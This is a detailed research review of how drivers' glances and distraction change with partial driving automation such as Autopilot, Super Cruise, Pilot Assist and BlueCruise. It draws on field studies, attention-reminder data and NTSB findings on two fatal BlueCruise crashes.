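The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute overstated the result of this analysis when it claimed that experienced users were almost twice as likely to drive distracted. The *odds* of a task that used the eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high, but tasks that needed both, such as texting, rose only from 24% of epochs to 32%, an increase of a third.

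The reanalysis also shows that the original result, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.0506), depended on the choice of data and adjustments. Dunn and colleagues used slightly more epochs and didn't adjust for traffic or weather. They found a clear result in the same direction, with the odds of a secondary task 1.38 times as high when the system was off (95% interval 1.16 to 1.64).

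Short random epochs don't seem to hide the change in where drivers look. In the study of owners, the epochs were random and only ten seconds long, yet the eyes-off-road share was still 1.56 times as high with the system on. The MIT researchers instead looked at the seconds around a switch-off, when drivers may have been at their most bored, and their figures of 36% and 24% give a ratio of 1.5. Drivers looked away more in the MIT study under both conditions, but the relative increase was about the same.

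**Glances during tasks only.** Russell and colleagues' main glance comparison covers only epochs with a secondary task, but leaving out the other epochs didn't hide an overall increase in looking away. It could have done so if drivers had taken on more tasks with the system on, but the borrowers took on fewer. When Dunn and colleagues included all epochs, the small increase became a small decrease, from 18.1% to 16.8%.

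**Low statistical power** is a good explanation for the unclear results from the 48 Tesla drivers, and possibly for some of those from Utah. It is a poor explanation for the results from the 120 borrowers. In the reanalysis, they looked away for 2.51 seconds per 15-second epoch with both features on and 2.20 with only one, a clearly significant difference of 0.31 seconds (p = 0.002). An increase as large as the owners' would be about 1.1 seconds per epoch, and with more than a thousand epochs in each condition, the researchers would almost certainly have found it.

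### Unfamiliar cars or weaker steering?

Ownership is a better-supported explanation than any of these. Dunn and colleagues propose that drivers first go through a "novelty" phase, when they test the system and don't yet trust it, and become overreliant only later. Owners averaged 50 hours of driving with the Level 2 system on during the study, compared with less than ten for borrowers. The owners had also used their systems before the study began, whereas most borrowers had little or no experience with one.

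A lack of trust may not be the reason, though. Russell and colleagues asked the borrowers to rate their trust in the automated steering from 1 to 7. The average was 5.6 at the start and barely higher after four weeks. The borrowers also tended to agree that they could rely on the steering while doing something else.

The two groups also differed when the system was off, with borrowers spending 7.8% of the time on glances unrelated to driving, compared with 4.4% for owners. Overreliance on the system can't explain that difference. Perhaps the borrowers were still getting used to an unfamiliar car, or perhaps the groups had different habits. Most of the owners were men, and nearly a quarter were 55 or older, while all the borrowers were under 55.

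The difference between owners and borrowers comes almost entirely from glances unrelated to driving. With the system on, these more than doubled among owners and fell by about a quarter among borrowers. The share of time spent on other off-road glances, mostly at mirrors and the instrument panel, rose by about one percentage point in both groups, so closer supervision of the system doesn't explain the difference.

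#### Cars that needed more help

Differences between the cars are harder to rule out. The borrowers expected their cars to stay in the middle of the lane, but Russell and colleagues note that most of the systems couldn't do this, which may have kept drivers watching the road. The owners' results suggest that steering matters. Owners looked away 14.8% of the time with cruise control alone, not significantly more than the 13.0% when it was available but inactive, and looked away much more only when the car was also steering. But in the Mercedes test cars, most of the increase in long glances at the touchscreen had already appeared with cruise control alone.

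Twelve of the 30 owners drove Teslas, compared with 24 of the 120 borrowers. Several of the other owners' cars also had weak steering assistance, so the comparison isn't simply between good systems and bad ones. Still, drivers new to Teslas looked away for longer in Gaspar and Carney's study, where ten commuters had the car for only a week. The 48 drivers on the long highway trip, who were also new to Teslas, looked away more during secondary tasks, though that difference could be chance. A capable system may therefore change drivers' glances before they have had much time to get used to it.

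Attention reminders probably don't account for the difference. The cars in both groups required hands on the wheel and didn't check where the driver was looking. Borrowers already had a hand on the wheel for 331 of the 449 alerts they received. Shutko and colleagues also found no relation between whether Tesla owners kept their hands on the wheel and where they looked, so a reminder that gets drivers to put a hand back on the wheel won't necessarily get them to look back at the road.

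#### How strong is the case for familiarity?

The evidence favours differences between drivers and cars as the explanation, rather than problems with how researchers sampled or counted glances. Drivers' familiarity with the automation probably explains part of the difference in results. The Utah project gives some support for this because it followed the same people over time. Strayer and colleagues found that after six to eight weeks of use, drivers' attention with the automation on had fallen on the simpler of two highways. But Cooper and colleagues point out that no single study had shown drivers passing through the phases that Dunn and colleagues describe. Comparing new borrowers with experienced owners can't show that progression, because they are different people in different cars.

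The result for borrowers isn't entirely certain, because Klauer, Han and colleagues found that 82 newcomers from the same field test spent more time looking away with Level 2 on. The result seems to depend partly on which drivers and periods of driving the researchers select.

According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), most earlier research used the first versions of Level 2 systems, in some cases with drivers who were new to the car. The systems have since changed. The foundation is now working with the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute on data from more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months.

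The older data could still help separate the effect of the car from the effect of experience. Russell and colleagues' published results combine all five models, so they don't show whether the 24 people who borrowed Teslas looked away more than those who borrowed an Infiniti or an Audi.

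## How do glances change over weeks of use and after attention reminders?

Researchers in three projects followed the same drivers for a month or more from their first day with a Level 2 system, so they didn't have to compare newcomers with owners. The projects used borrowed Volvos, borrowed Tesla Model 3s and the mixed fleet in Utah. Drivers' habits changed in all three, but only the Model 3 researchers coded where drivers looked. Around Autopilot's attention reminders, those drivers watched the road about as much in the fourth week as in the first. When they looked elsewhere, they looked less at the car's screen and more towards their laps.

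### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) lent ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They defined disengagement as handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, but not before, drivers did these things more often with Pilot Assist than in manual driving. With cruise control alone, they did them about as often as in manual driving, or less. According to IIHS's corrected figures, drivers using Pilot Assist were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start, partly because they hardly ever did it at first.

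The same team later added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024, *Rinse and repeat*). They separated the groups because Volvo updated the cars' software twice between 2016 and 2019. Group A is the original ten drivers, with revised data, so only groups B and C are new evidence.

Coders in both studies recorded visual-manual tasks, not glances. These tasks take a hand and usually the eyes, and include holding a phone, pressing buttons, eating and grooming. Coders would therefore count a driver who ate while watching the road as busy, but not one who gazed at the scenery.

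| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

The percentages are shares of highway driving time spent on visual-manual tasks. In both groups A and B, the share was lower with Pilot Assist than without it at first, and higher later. In group C, the share with Pilot Assist was about a third from the start.

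The last column shows why the results for groups A and B need caution. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes of coded driving in the second half of their month. They spent 24% of that time, roughly nine minutes, on eating, grooming and similar tasks, and one or two long meals could account for most of it. Group A's rise in phone handling comes from similarly little data. Drivers handled a phone for 6.3% of a single hour, in about seven episodes that averaged 33 seconds each.

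The mix of drivers using Pilot Assist may also have changed. Reagan and colleagues suggest that some drivers tried the automation cautiously and then decided not to use it. If careful drivers stop using it after two weeks, the remaining users will be more occupied with other tasks on average, even if none of them has changed their behavior.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says that all three groups did more visual-manual tasks when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. For groups A and B, this is true only in the second half of the month. Over the whole month, with each percentage weighted by the hours it covers, group A's rate was about 11% with Pilot Assist and 14% in manual driving, and group B's was about 11% and 12%.

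#### Weeks or hours?

The nine drivers in group C supplied about four-fifths of all the Pilot Assist driving, and they did not get significantly busier over the month. This may not count against gradual complacency, because they had far more practice than the other drivers. They averaged two hours of coded driving with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while drivers in groups A and B averaged 16 to 18 minutes in the entire month. At that rate, a group C driver would have passed the others' monthly total by about the third day. If drivers adapt according to hours of use rather than days with the car, group C may have changed almost at once, and comparing one fortnight with the next would miss it.

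Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) favour a similar explanation in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. They suggest that driving a lot on highways, where the system performs well, may bring the change on sooner.

Other differences could also explain group C's results. The researchers had changed how they recruited drivers, and group C's training emphasised the system's benefits, while the earlier groups heard more about its limits. The software also differed, though Reagan, quoted by IIHS, could not say whether that mattered. Group C's drivers held a phone for 9% of all their driving time but actively handled one for only 0.5%. Holding a phone is weak evidence of where someone is looking, and in a group of nine, one driver who habitually held a phone could account for much of the 9%.

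### The system or the borrowed car?

People also relax in an unfamiliar car as they get to know it, whether or not it steers itself. The Volvo data show signs of this in manual driving, where the odds of a visual-manual task rose from the first half of the month to the second by 39% in group A and 53% in group C. The odds did not clearly change in group B.

The Utah project is a better test because its drivers had one day a week without automation. Cooper and colleagues found that drivers did more visual-manual tasks and used their phones more as the weeks passed, and that the increase was about the same whether the automation was on or off. Texting was very rare in the first week and fairly steady after that, so drivers may have been more careful while the cameras were new. The later results also come from fewer people, with 30 drivers in week 3 but only 12 in week 8.

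A rise in distraction over the first month could mean that drivers are becoming complacent about the automation, or that they are getting used to the car or the cameras. Researchers need to track manual driving over the same weeks to tell these explanations apart, and the Model 3 study did not do so.

In Utah, drivers who received system warnings received more of them over time (p = 0.002), although they used the automation no more than before. Some received a warning every half hour and others nearly two a minute. All but one of the 30 drove cars that issued warnings when they sensed too little force on the steering wheel, as the Model 3s did.

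### How Autopilot's reminders escalate

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 first-time users, 12 of them men, over 12,161 miles of driving with Autopilot. The Model 3 had a driver-facing camera, but at the time Autopilot did not use it to check attention. Instead, Autopilot relied on the force sensor in the steering wheel, and its reminders escalated in four stages.

| Stage | On the centre screen | Sound | What the car does |
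|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request for slight turning force, a flashing blue light | None | Drives on |
| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Drives on |
| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Drives on |
| 4 | Large red hands and a notice that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot |

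The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10. The third moved to the fourth so quickly that no sequence ended at the third stage. The car sometimes skipped stages, and three times it went straight from the silent first stage to the lockout.

Drivers could stop the sequence of attention reminders without looking up. In two-thirds of cases they nudged the steering wheel, and in another 14% they turned one of its scroll wheels. In 126 cases they nudged the steering wheel with a knee or another body part.

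The sensor also couldn't detect a hand that rested on the wheel without turning it. In just over half of the epochs with only a first-stage reminder, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, as Tesla requires. Such a reminder is a poor indicator of inattention because some attentive drivers get one, while a driver who reads messages with an arm hanging from the wheel may not.

### More reminders, but fewer that escalate

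The car issued 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage. The table gives the estimated rates per 1,000 miles on Autopilot and the number of lockouts.

| Week | First-stage reminders | Escalated reminders | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26% (95% interval 15 to 38%) and escalated reminders fell by 64% (23 to 83%).

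Reminders to drivers with no hand on the wheel rose by much more than the 26% increase in all reminders. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in week 1, but only 43% in week 4. Applying those percentages to the reminder rates gives about 50 hands-off reminders per 1,000 miles in week 1 and about 190 in week 4, more than three times as many. Reminders to drivers who were already touching the wheel fell from about 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, so drivers got better at satisfying the sensor when they did hold the wheel. These figures are rough because coders could not see the drivers' hands during every reminder.

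It is less certain how many drivers changed in this way. Drivers received an average of 276 reminders, with a standard deviation of 381, so a few drivers received far more than the rest. The interval of 15 to 38% is almost exactly what you get by adjusting for each driver's usual rate and then treating every reminder as a separate event. It doesn't account for the possibility that one or two heavy users became much more relaxed while the others stayed the same.

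The fall in escalations has the same weakness. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, and so accounted for at least a sixth of all escalations. Mueller and colleagues regard lockouts as a useful deterrent for people who persistently misuse the system, and this driver did respond to the alerts faster over time. But one driver's behavior over a month can't show how lockouts affect drivers in general.

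Some lockouts may have resulted partly from misunderstanding. Coders could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 epochs, and in eight of those the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first reminder appeared. A new user already holding the wheel might not have known what else to do. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, sometimes within two seconds, which suggests that they hadn't taken in the on-screen notice. Distraction also contributed, since drivers spent about half of the ten seconds before an escalated sequence doing something unrelated to driving, compared with a quarter before a simple reminder.

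### Where drivers looked before, during and after a reminder

Before a first-stage reminder, drivers looked at the road, mirrors or windows 77% of the time. This fell to 56% during the reminder and recovered to 74% in the ten seconds afterwards. During the reminder, drivers spent almost all of the lost time looking at the centre screen, whose share rose from 12% to 32%. The share of time they spent looking down or over the shoulder stayed at 11 or 12%.

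The reminder appears on the screen and makes no sound, so drivers have to look there to read it. The extra looking is brief, because the average first-stage reminder lasted three seconds, and a fifth of that is 0.6 seconds, or one short glance. Even at the week 4 rate, it adds up to about three and a half minutes per 1,000 miles.

But the reminders showed no clear benefit to drivers' attention. Drivers made the small turn of the wheel that the car required, yet they watched the road slightly less in the ten seconds after a reminder than before it. Like Shutko and colleagues' results, this gives no sign that putting a hand back on the wheel brings drivers' eyes back to the road.

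When reminders escalated to sounds and flashing lights, drivers' on-road share was 62% before the sequence, 45% during it and 50% afterwards. Coders had glance data for only 30 of these epochs, so each figure could be off by about 12 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The figures provide no evidence that drivers looked at the road more once the alarm had stopped, but they also do not show that the sounds and lights fail to get drivers to look up.

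#### From the first week to the fourth

In periods with a first-stage reminder, the share of time drivers spent looking down or over the shoulder rose by nine percentage points (7 to 11) over the month, while the share spent looking at the screen fell by eight points (6 to 10). These changes nearly cancelled out, so the share of time spent looking at the road hardly changed.

The eyes-off-road share rose by nine points if glances at the screen count as looking at the road, and by about one point if they count as looking away. In a 23-second epoch, the driver spent about two seconds less looking at the screen and two seconds more looking down or behind.

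This change is probably for the worse, though less so than "nine points more off-road" implies. Newcomers have reason to look at the screen, to find the menus and check whether Autosteer is on, and need to do so less after a few weeks. Drivers spent nine percentage points more of these epochs on things unrelated to driving, such as phones and food, instead of using the time they saved to watch the road. A driver looking into their lap is less likely to notice a silent flash on the screen.

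In the first week, most reminders came when drivers had a hand on the wheel, but by the fourth, most came when they had both hands off. Drivers with both hands off the wheel are more likely to be holding a phone. The rise in looking down may therefore reflect when the car issued reminders as well as any change in how drivers behaved over the whole trip.

### Do drivers learn how long they can look away?

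Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers internalise the reminder sequence and find "windows of opportunity" for other activities. They had expected something like this because earlier work by Atwood, Guo and Blanco suggested that people develop an internal sense of when a reminder will come. On this account, drivers learn to look away or let go more often but for shorter periods, so the car issues more first-stage reminders and fewer escalated ones. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said in its announcement that drivers had learned that paying attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

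The opposite trends in the two kinds of reminder fit this account. So does the finding that drivers who let go of the wheel again after a reminder ended did so about a second sooner by week 4 than in week 1.

But the evidence that drivers learn when reminders are due is weak. A driver who knew the timing could nudge the wheel just before a reminder and never see it, so reminders would become rarer rather than more common. Drivers also ended the first stage of the reminder after about three seconds on average, and slightly sooner in later weeks than in the first, though they could often have ignored it for 15 seconds without hearing a tone.

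According to the published abstract, people learned to respond more quickly, and first-stage reminders got about 0.4 seconds shorter from week 1 to week 4. Yet drivers whose hands were off the wheel took just as long to put one back, 2.8 seconds in both weeks. The reminders probably got shorter because drivers had learned what the sensor required, rather than because they had become more alert. Most of the results fit a simpler explanation, that drivers discovered the first reminder is harmless and a nudge clears it. On this account, they stopped worrying about triggering it and stopped letting it escalate, and they didn't need to time anything because the car did it for them.

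In either case, drivers were learning what Autopilot required of their hands. It did not time their glances, so it could not teach them how long they could look away. Mueller and colleagues found that escalation was more likely when drivers spent more time on unrelated activities and less likely when they spent more time with two hands on the wheel, but time spent looking off the road had no clear effect. Gershon (2026), one of the study's researchers, writes more cautiously in *Human-aware automation* that drivers "seem to learn" the sequences and get better at finding brief windows.

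These readings apply only to glances within ten seconds of a reminder, so the study can't establish how glances changed over whole trips. At 60 mph, the 12,161 miles driven on Autopilot would take about 200 hours. The coded epochs total at most 25 hours, so coders saw at most about an eighth of that driving. If a driver learned to rest an arm on the wheel and read for a minute at a time, the car would issue no reminder and the coders would never see it. Drivers might equally have become more watchful between reminders.

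It also measured shares of time, so it can't show whether single glances got longer. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 45 people through five 25-minute simulator drives in two experiments. They found that single glances away from the road depended on repeated use and on whether the system ever reached its limits.

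In one of the experiments, the system sometimes reached a limit and told the driver to take over. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that these events kept drivers monitoring, and that drivers adapt more to what happens on their drives than to the number of drives. The experiment used a simulated city, and the car warned drivers about where they were looking rather than about their hands, so the result may not apply to Autopilot on a highway. If it does, it would help explain why a few weeks with one system changed drivers more than the same period with another.

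First-stage reminders rose only slightly between the third and fourth weeks, from 328 to 331 per 1,000 miles. The drivers' habits may have settled by then, but Mueller and colleagues say they can't tell from a single month. The MIT group has begun following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer than that.

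## What happens to glances when the system is hands-free and a camera watches the driver?

Hands-free systems can't use the force of a driver's hands on the wheel to monitor attention, so they use a camera pointed at the driver. MIT's study of GM Super Cruise recorded where drivers looked around the moments when the car stopped steering, but it can't show whether the camera kept their eyes on the road the rest of the time. Investigators of two fatal crashes involving Ford BlueCruise found two ways the camera system can register a driver as attentive when the driver isn't watching the road.

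### What the camera measures

Autopilot's wheel-based reminders depended on the driver's hands, while a camera estimates the direction of the head, the eyes or both. Super Cruise uses head pose, according to *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving* by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer. A system that tracks only the head could miss glances by drivers who move their eyes but barely turn their heads.

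BlueCruise estimates gaze as well as head position. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the two crashes, describes the system in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E. It uses a camera on top of the steering column to sort the driver's gaze into zones such as the windscreen, instrument panel, centre screen, side windows and footwells, and counts only gaze at the windscreen as attentive.

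The car issues an alert when the driver looks away for five seconds straight. The alert is a message on the instrument panel and a chime, which sound and appear together unless the driver is looking at the panel, in which case the chime comes three seconds after the message. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally brakes to about 6 mph or to a stop. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, it also issues an alert after 15 seconds without any force on the wheel.

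The five-second count restarts whenever the camera detects the driver's eyes on the windscreen for at least 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look down for 4.8 seconds, look up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for a whole trip without an alert, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time.

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. The car must alert the driver after three seconds of looking away. It must also detect repeated shorter looks away, including those that add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds. Only a two-second look at the road resets that count.

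### When Super Cruise stops steering

Gershon and colleagues lent a 2018 Cadillac CT6 to each of 14 drivers around Boston for a month, and published their full analysis in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving* (2023). The drivers covered 5,514 miles with Super Cruise on. The system prompted them to take over 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. This happened when its sensing or planning failed, when road conditions no longer suited it (in a construction zone, for example), or when the driver accelerated beyond what the cruise control could handle.

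The researchers analysed 187 of these disengagements, all with the driver's eyes and hands visible and Super Cruise on for at least ten seconds beforehand. Coders labelled each frame from ten seconds before each disengagement to ten seconds after it. In 89% of the events, the car stopped steering but kept controlling its speed.

| Measure | Ten seconds before | Ten seconds after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the road, 15th percentile | 0.58 | 0.54 |
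| Share of time on the road, median | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Share of time on the road, 85th percentile | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Length of a look at the road, 15th percentile | 0.50 s | 0.43 s |
| Length of a look at the road, median | 2.02 s | 1.45 s |
| Length of a look at the road, 85th percentile | 6.63 s | 1.77 s |

#### How the quantile model works

An ordinary regression estimates how an average changes. Quantile regression estimates how a chosen point in the ranking changes, such as the median epoch or the one that would rank 85th out of 100. For the share of time on the road, the model has roughly this form:

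*Q*(share) = *a* + *b* × *P* + *u*

*P* is 0 before the disengagement and 1 after it, and *u* is a correction for the individual driver, as in the Autopilot model. For the median, *a* is 0.91 and *b* is −0.22.

The computer chooses *a* and *b* to minimise the total penalty for misses. For the median, an estimate that is too low gets the same penalty as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best estimate has half of the epochs on either side. For the 85th percentile, the penalty is 0.85 for each unit too low and 0.15 for each unit too high, which raises the estimate until only about 15% of the epochs lie above it.

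The method is useful for glance lengths because a few long looks can dominate an average. Suppose a driver's five looks at the road last 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 12 seconds, and then only the longest changes, shrinking to 4 seconds. The mean falls from 3.9 to 2.3 seconds, which could be mistaken for a large drop in looks generally, but the median stays at 2 seconds. The model distinguishes a change in the longest looks from a general change by estimating several points in the ranking from shortest to longest.

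Similarly, the Super Cruise drivers' long looks at the road shortened by almost five seconds, while the change in their median look was not statistically significant. The size of the drop is uncertain because the 95% interval for long looks before the disengagement runs from about 2 to 11 seconds.

#### Where the eyes went instead

On average, the share of time drivers spent looking at the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%, presumably because they wanted to find out what the car had just done. Drivers also put other activities aside, as the share for the lap and centre screen fell from 8% to 3%. But most of the panel's gain came from time looking at the road, which fell from 80% to 69%.

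Drivers shifted their gaze between areas more often after the disengagements, 1,218 times compared with 845 before, but their looks away from the road did not get clearly longer. The average look at the panel lasted 0.71 seconds before the disengagement and 0.84 seconds after it, and the difference wasn't significant.

Gershon and colleagues report that shifts from the road to the panel rose by 57% after a disengagement, from 262 to 412, while shifts from the panel back to the road rose by 222%, from 156 to 503. These increases should be similar, since a driver who looks at the panel has to look away from it again. The likely reason they differ is that about a hundred looks at the panel began just after the disengagement, but the researchers counted them as "before" because the preceding look at the road had started before it. If so, drivers looked from the road to the panel about three times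 as often after a disengagement as before, and the 57% is much too low.

#### How long recovery takes

The researchers measured recovery with an algorithm that finds the moments at which a series changes its behaviour. Drivers quickly put their hands back on the wheel. Before the disengagement, they had both hands off it 78% of the time. This changed little for the first 0.6 seconds afterwards, then drivers took hold of the wheel over the next 0.9 seconds, and the share with a hand on it was steady from 1.5 seconds onwards.

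Drivers' eyes took four times as long to start returning to the road. The share of time they spent looking at the road dropped after 0.3 seconds and began to recover only 6.1 seconds after the disengagement, by which time a car at 65 mph has travelled about 177 metres. It was still below its earlier level when the coded video ended at ten seconds, so the time to full recovery is unknown.

Drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to start steering, compared with 1.8 seconds for those with a hand on it. Super Cruise keeps centring the car until the driver steers, so the extra 0.6 seconds may matter less than it seems, though it would matter more if the car had misread the lane and the driver had to correct it at once.

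#### Why this is the reverse of a switch-off by the driver

The MIT researchers found the opposite pattern among Tesla owners who switched Autopilot off themselves. Those owners looked away from the road less after the switch-off, with the share falling from 36% to 24%. A driver who decides to take over knows why and has often already looked up to prepare, whereas a driver whose system switches itself off has to look for the reason afterwards.

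In the periods before disengagements, Super Cruise drivers looked away from the road about 20% of the time and Autopilot drivers 36%, and both studies counted mirrors as off-road. This difference doesn't show that the camera made Cadillac drivers more attentive, because the studies differed in other ways. The Cadillac drivers had borrowed the car for a month, whereas the Tesla drivers were owners. The Autopilot drivers chose when to disengage, often with a lane change or an exit coming up, whereas the car initiated the Super Cruise disengagements. The cars also had different displays, and Super Cruise works only on mapped highways.

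The figures for the ten seconds afterwards are even less comparable, because the Tesla owners were driving manually, while most Cadillac drivers still had cruise control on and some may have switched Super Cruise back on. Gershon and colleagues also did not compare Super Cruise with ordinary manual driving in the same car, so they could not measure its overall effect on glances.

### Does the design of the system change how often drivers check it?

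If drivers look at the panel to find out what the car is doing, a clearer design might reduce those looks. *Eyes Off the Road* (Thondaiman, Omidokun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 drivers in a simulator, not on the road. The study kept the car's abilities the same and changed only how the car grouped its functions and indicated which were on.

In the modular design, drivers activated each function separately. The integrated design put all the functions under a single control and switched between them depending on the situation. The hybrid design combined the speed control functions but kept steering separate. Drivers with the hybrid design kept a steadier gaze on the road and made fewer unnecessary checks. Drivers with the modular design spent significantly more time checking the status display.

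The result supports the idea that drivers sometimes look away because they are uncertain about the automation rather than bored. It doesn't show that a hybrid design would help for long in a real car, because people in a single simulator drive are still learning the controls and have no reason to answer real messages. Drivers who have used a modular system for months may check it less often.

### Two crashes with BlueCruise

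On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda CR-V on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another hit two stationary cars in a Philadelphia work zone at 72 mph, killing both of their drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered to avoid the crashes. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because false alarms could make it brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking didn't activate in either crash, so the main safeguard was the driver watching the road.

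#### San Antonio: short looks at a map

The driver told police he was following directions to a charging station, and the car's monitoring data show him looking back and forth between the centre screen and the road. The NTSB gives this sequence for the last five seconds.

| Where he looked | Screen | Road | Screen | Road | Screen | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

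The driver looked at the screen for four of those five seconds, but none of his glances lasted two seconds. A study that counted only long glances would have recorded nothing unusual. The total time for the cluster of glances is a much better measure of the danger.

The monitoring software rated him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. Each brief look at the road restarted the five-second count. Two seconds before the crash, he was looking at the screen, according to the gaze data, but a still image from that moment shows his head facing forward and turned slightly to the right. A system that tracked only his head might have recorded a look at the road.

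The road was straight and lit, and the driver had a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds. But it is hard to notice an unexpected stationary car in glances of 0.4 seconds. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe in which people briefly viewed driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards.

The car had also sounded two alerts for longer looks away, at 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He looked back at the road after the second one, but was looking at the screen again within three seconds.

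The recordings show the driver looking away for about 10 to 13 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. NTSB calculates 14 to 20 seconds, but that total fits a slightly longer period, because the first look must have begun at least 34 seconds before the crash to trigger an alert at 29 seconds. He may have looked away more during the stretches that the car didn't record.

#### Philadelphia: a phone in front of the windscreen

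The NTSB estimates that the 23-year-old driver in Philadelphia had a blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. A blood test also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. She was driving about 27 mph over the work zone's speed limit.

The software recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds before the crash and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from two seconds before the crash shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, and investigators couldn't examine the phone, so they don't know what was on it.

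The NTSB tested whether the camera system could have misclassified a look at a phone as a look at the road. In a parked Mach-E, investigators had a man hold a phone on top of the steering wheel, as in the crash image. When he looked at the phone, the system classified his gaze as being on the windscreen, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, the system correctly classified his gaze as being on the instruments.

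The camera had estimated the direction of his gaze well enough, but it sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it can't see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Eye trackers in research cars have the same weakness when glances are coded by direction instead of by target. Human coders with a second video of the cabin are more likely to notice the phone.

The driver may also have been looking at the road without taking it in. Alcohol slows responses, and Ford's camera system detects only distraction, not impairment or drowsiness. The NTSB lists alcohol, probable phone use, overreliance on the automation and speed as causes that may have interacted. The evidence doesn't establish how much the phone contributed.

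#### What NTSB recommended

NTSB recommended that the US road safety regulator require three improvements to driver monitoring in new cars with Level 2 systems, and that Ford make the same changes to its new vehicles:

- The car should warn drivers about short looks away that add up over a longer period.
- It should distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it.
- It should use more than one kind of alert, such as sound and vibration, and time the alerts to keep looks away short.

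The NTSB also asked Ford to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and to limit speeding with the system on. The journalist David Shepardson reported that Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and that the regulator had three investigations of BlueCruise pending. The NTSB can't compel Ford or the regulator to act.

A limit on accumulated looks makes sense, but it might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. Under Euro NCAP's ten-second rule, the two long looks would have triggered a warning no later than the alert the driver actually received, eight seconds before impact, but only if he never looked at the road for two seconds in between. If he did, the count would have restarted, and the recorded looks would have reached ten seconds only shortly before the crash, if at all. A rule requiring a longer look at the road after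 each alert would address his behaviour more directly, since he responded to the alert and then went straight back to the map.

NTSB also credits Ford with monitoring drivers' gaze, which it considers better than relying on the steering wheel alone. The two crashes show how camera monitoring can fail, but not how often it does, because the investigators had no record of drivers whom an alert prompted to look back at the road in time.

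### Do drivers learn what the camera accepts?

Jennifer Homendy, the board's chair, opened its March 2026 meeting on the crashes with remarks that cited a joint study by IIHS and MIT on how drivers adapt to safeguards. She called its results "extremely concerning". *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (Homendy) doesn't name the study, but the description matches Mueller and colleagues' study of 14 people new to Autopilot, and *April Updates on AgeLab Driving Research* (Wu, 2026) identifies it as the AgeLab's study with IIHS. Over a month, those drivers triggered more first-stage reminders and fewer escalated ones.

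Homendy left out the more hopeful half of the conclusion, in which Mueller and colleagues argue that if drivers can learn a system's limits, strong safeguards can also teach them safer habits. The NTSB report describes the study's finding imprecisely when it says that drivers were warned every 3.2 miles for having their hands off the wheel. That is the rate for all reminders, many of which came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

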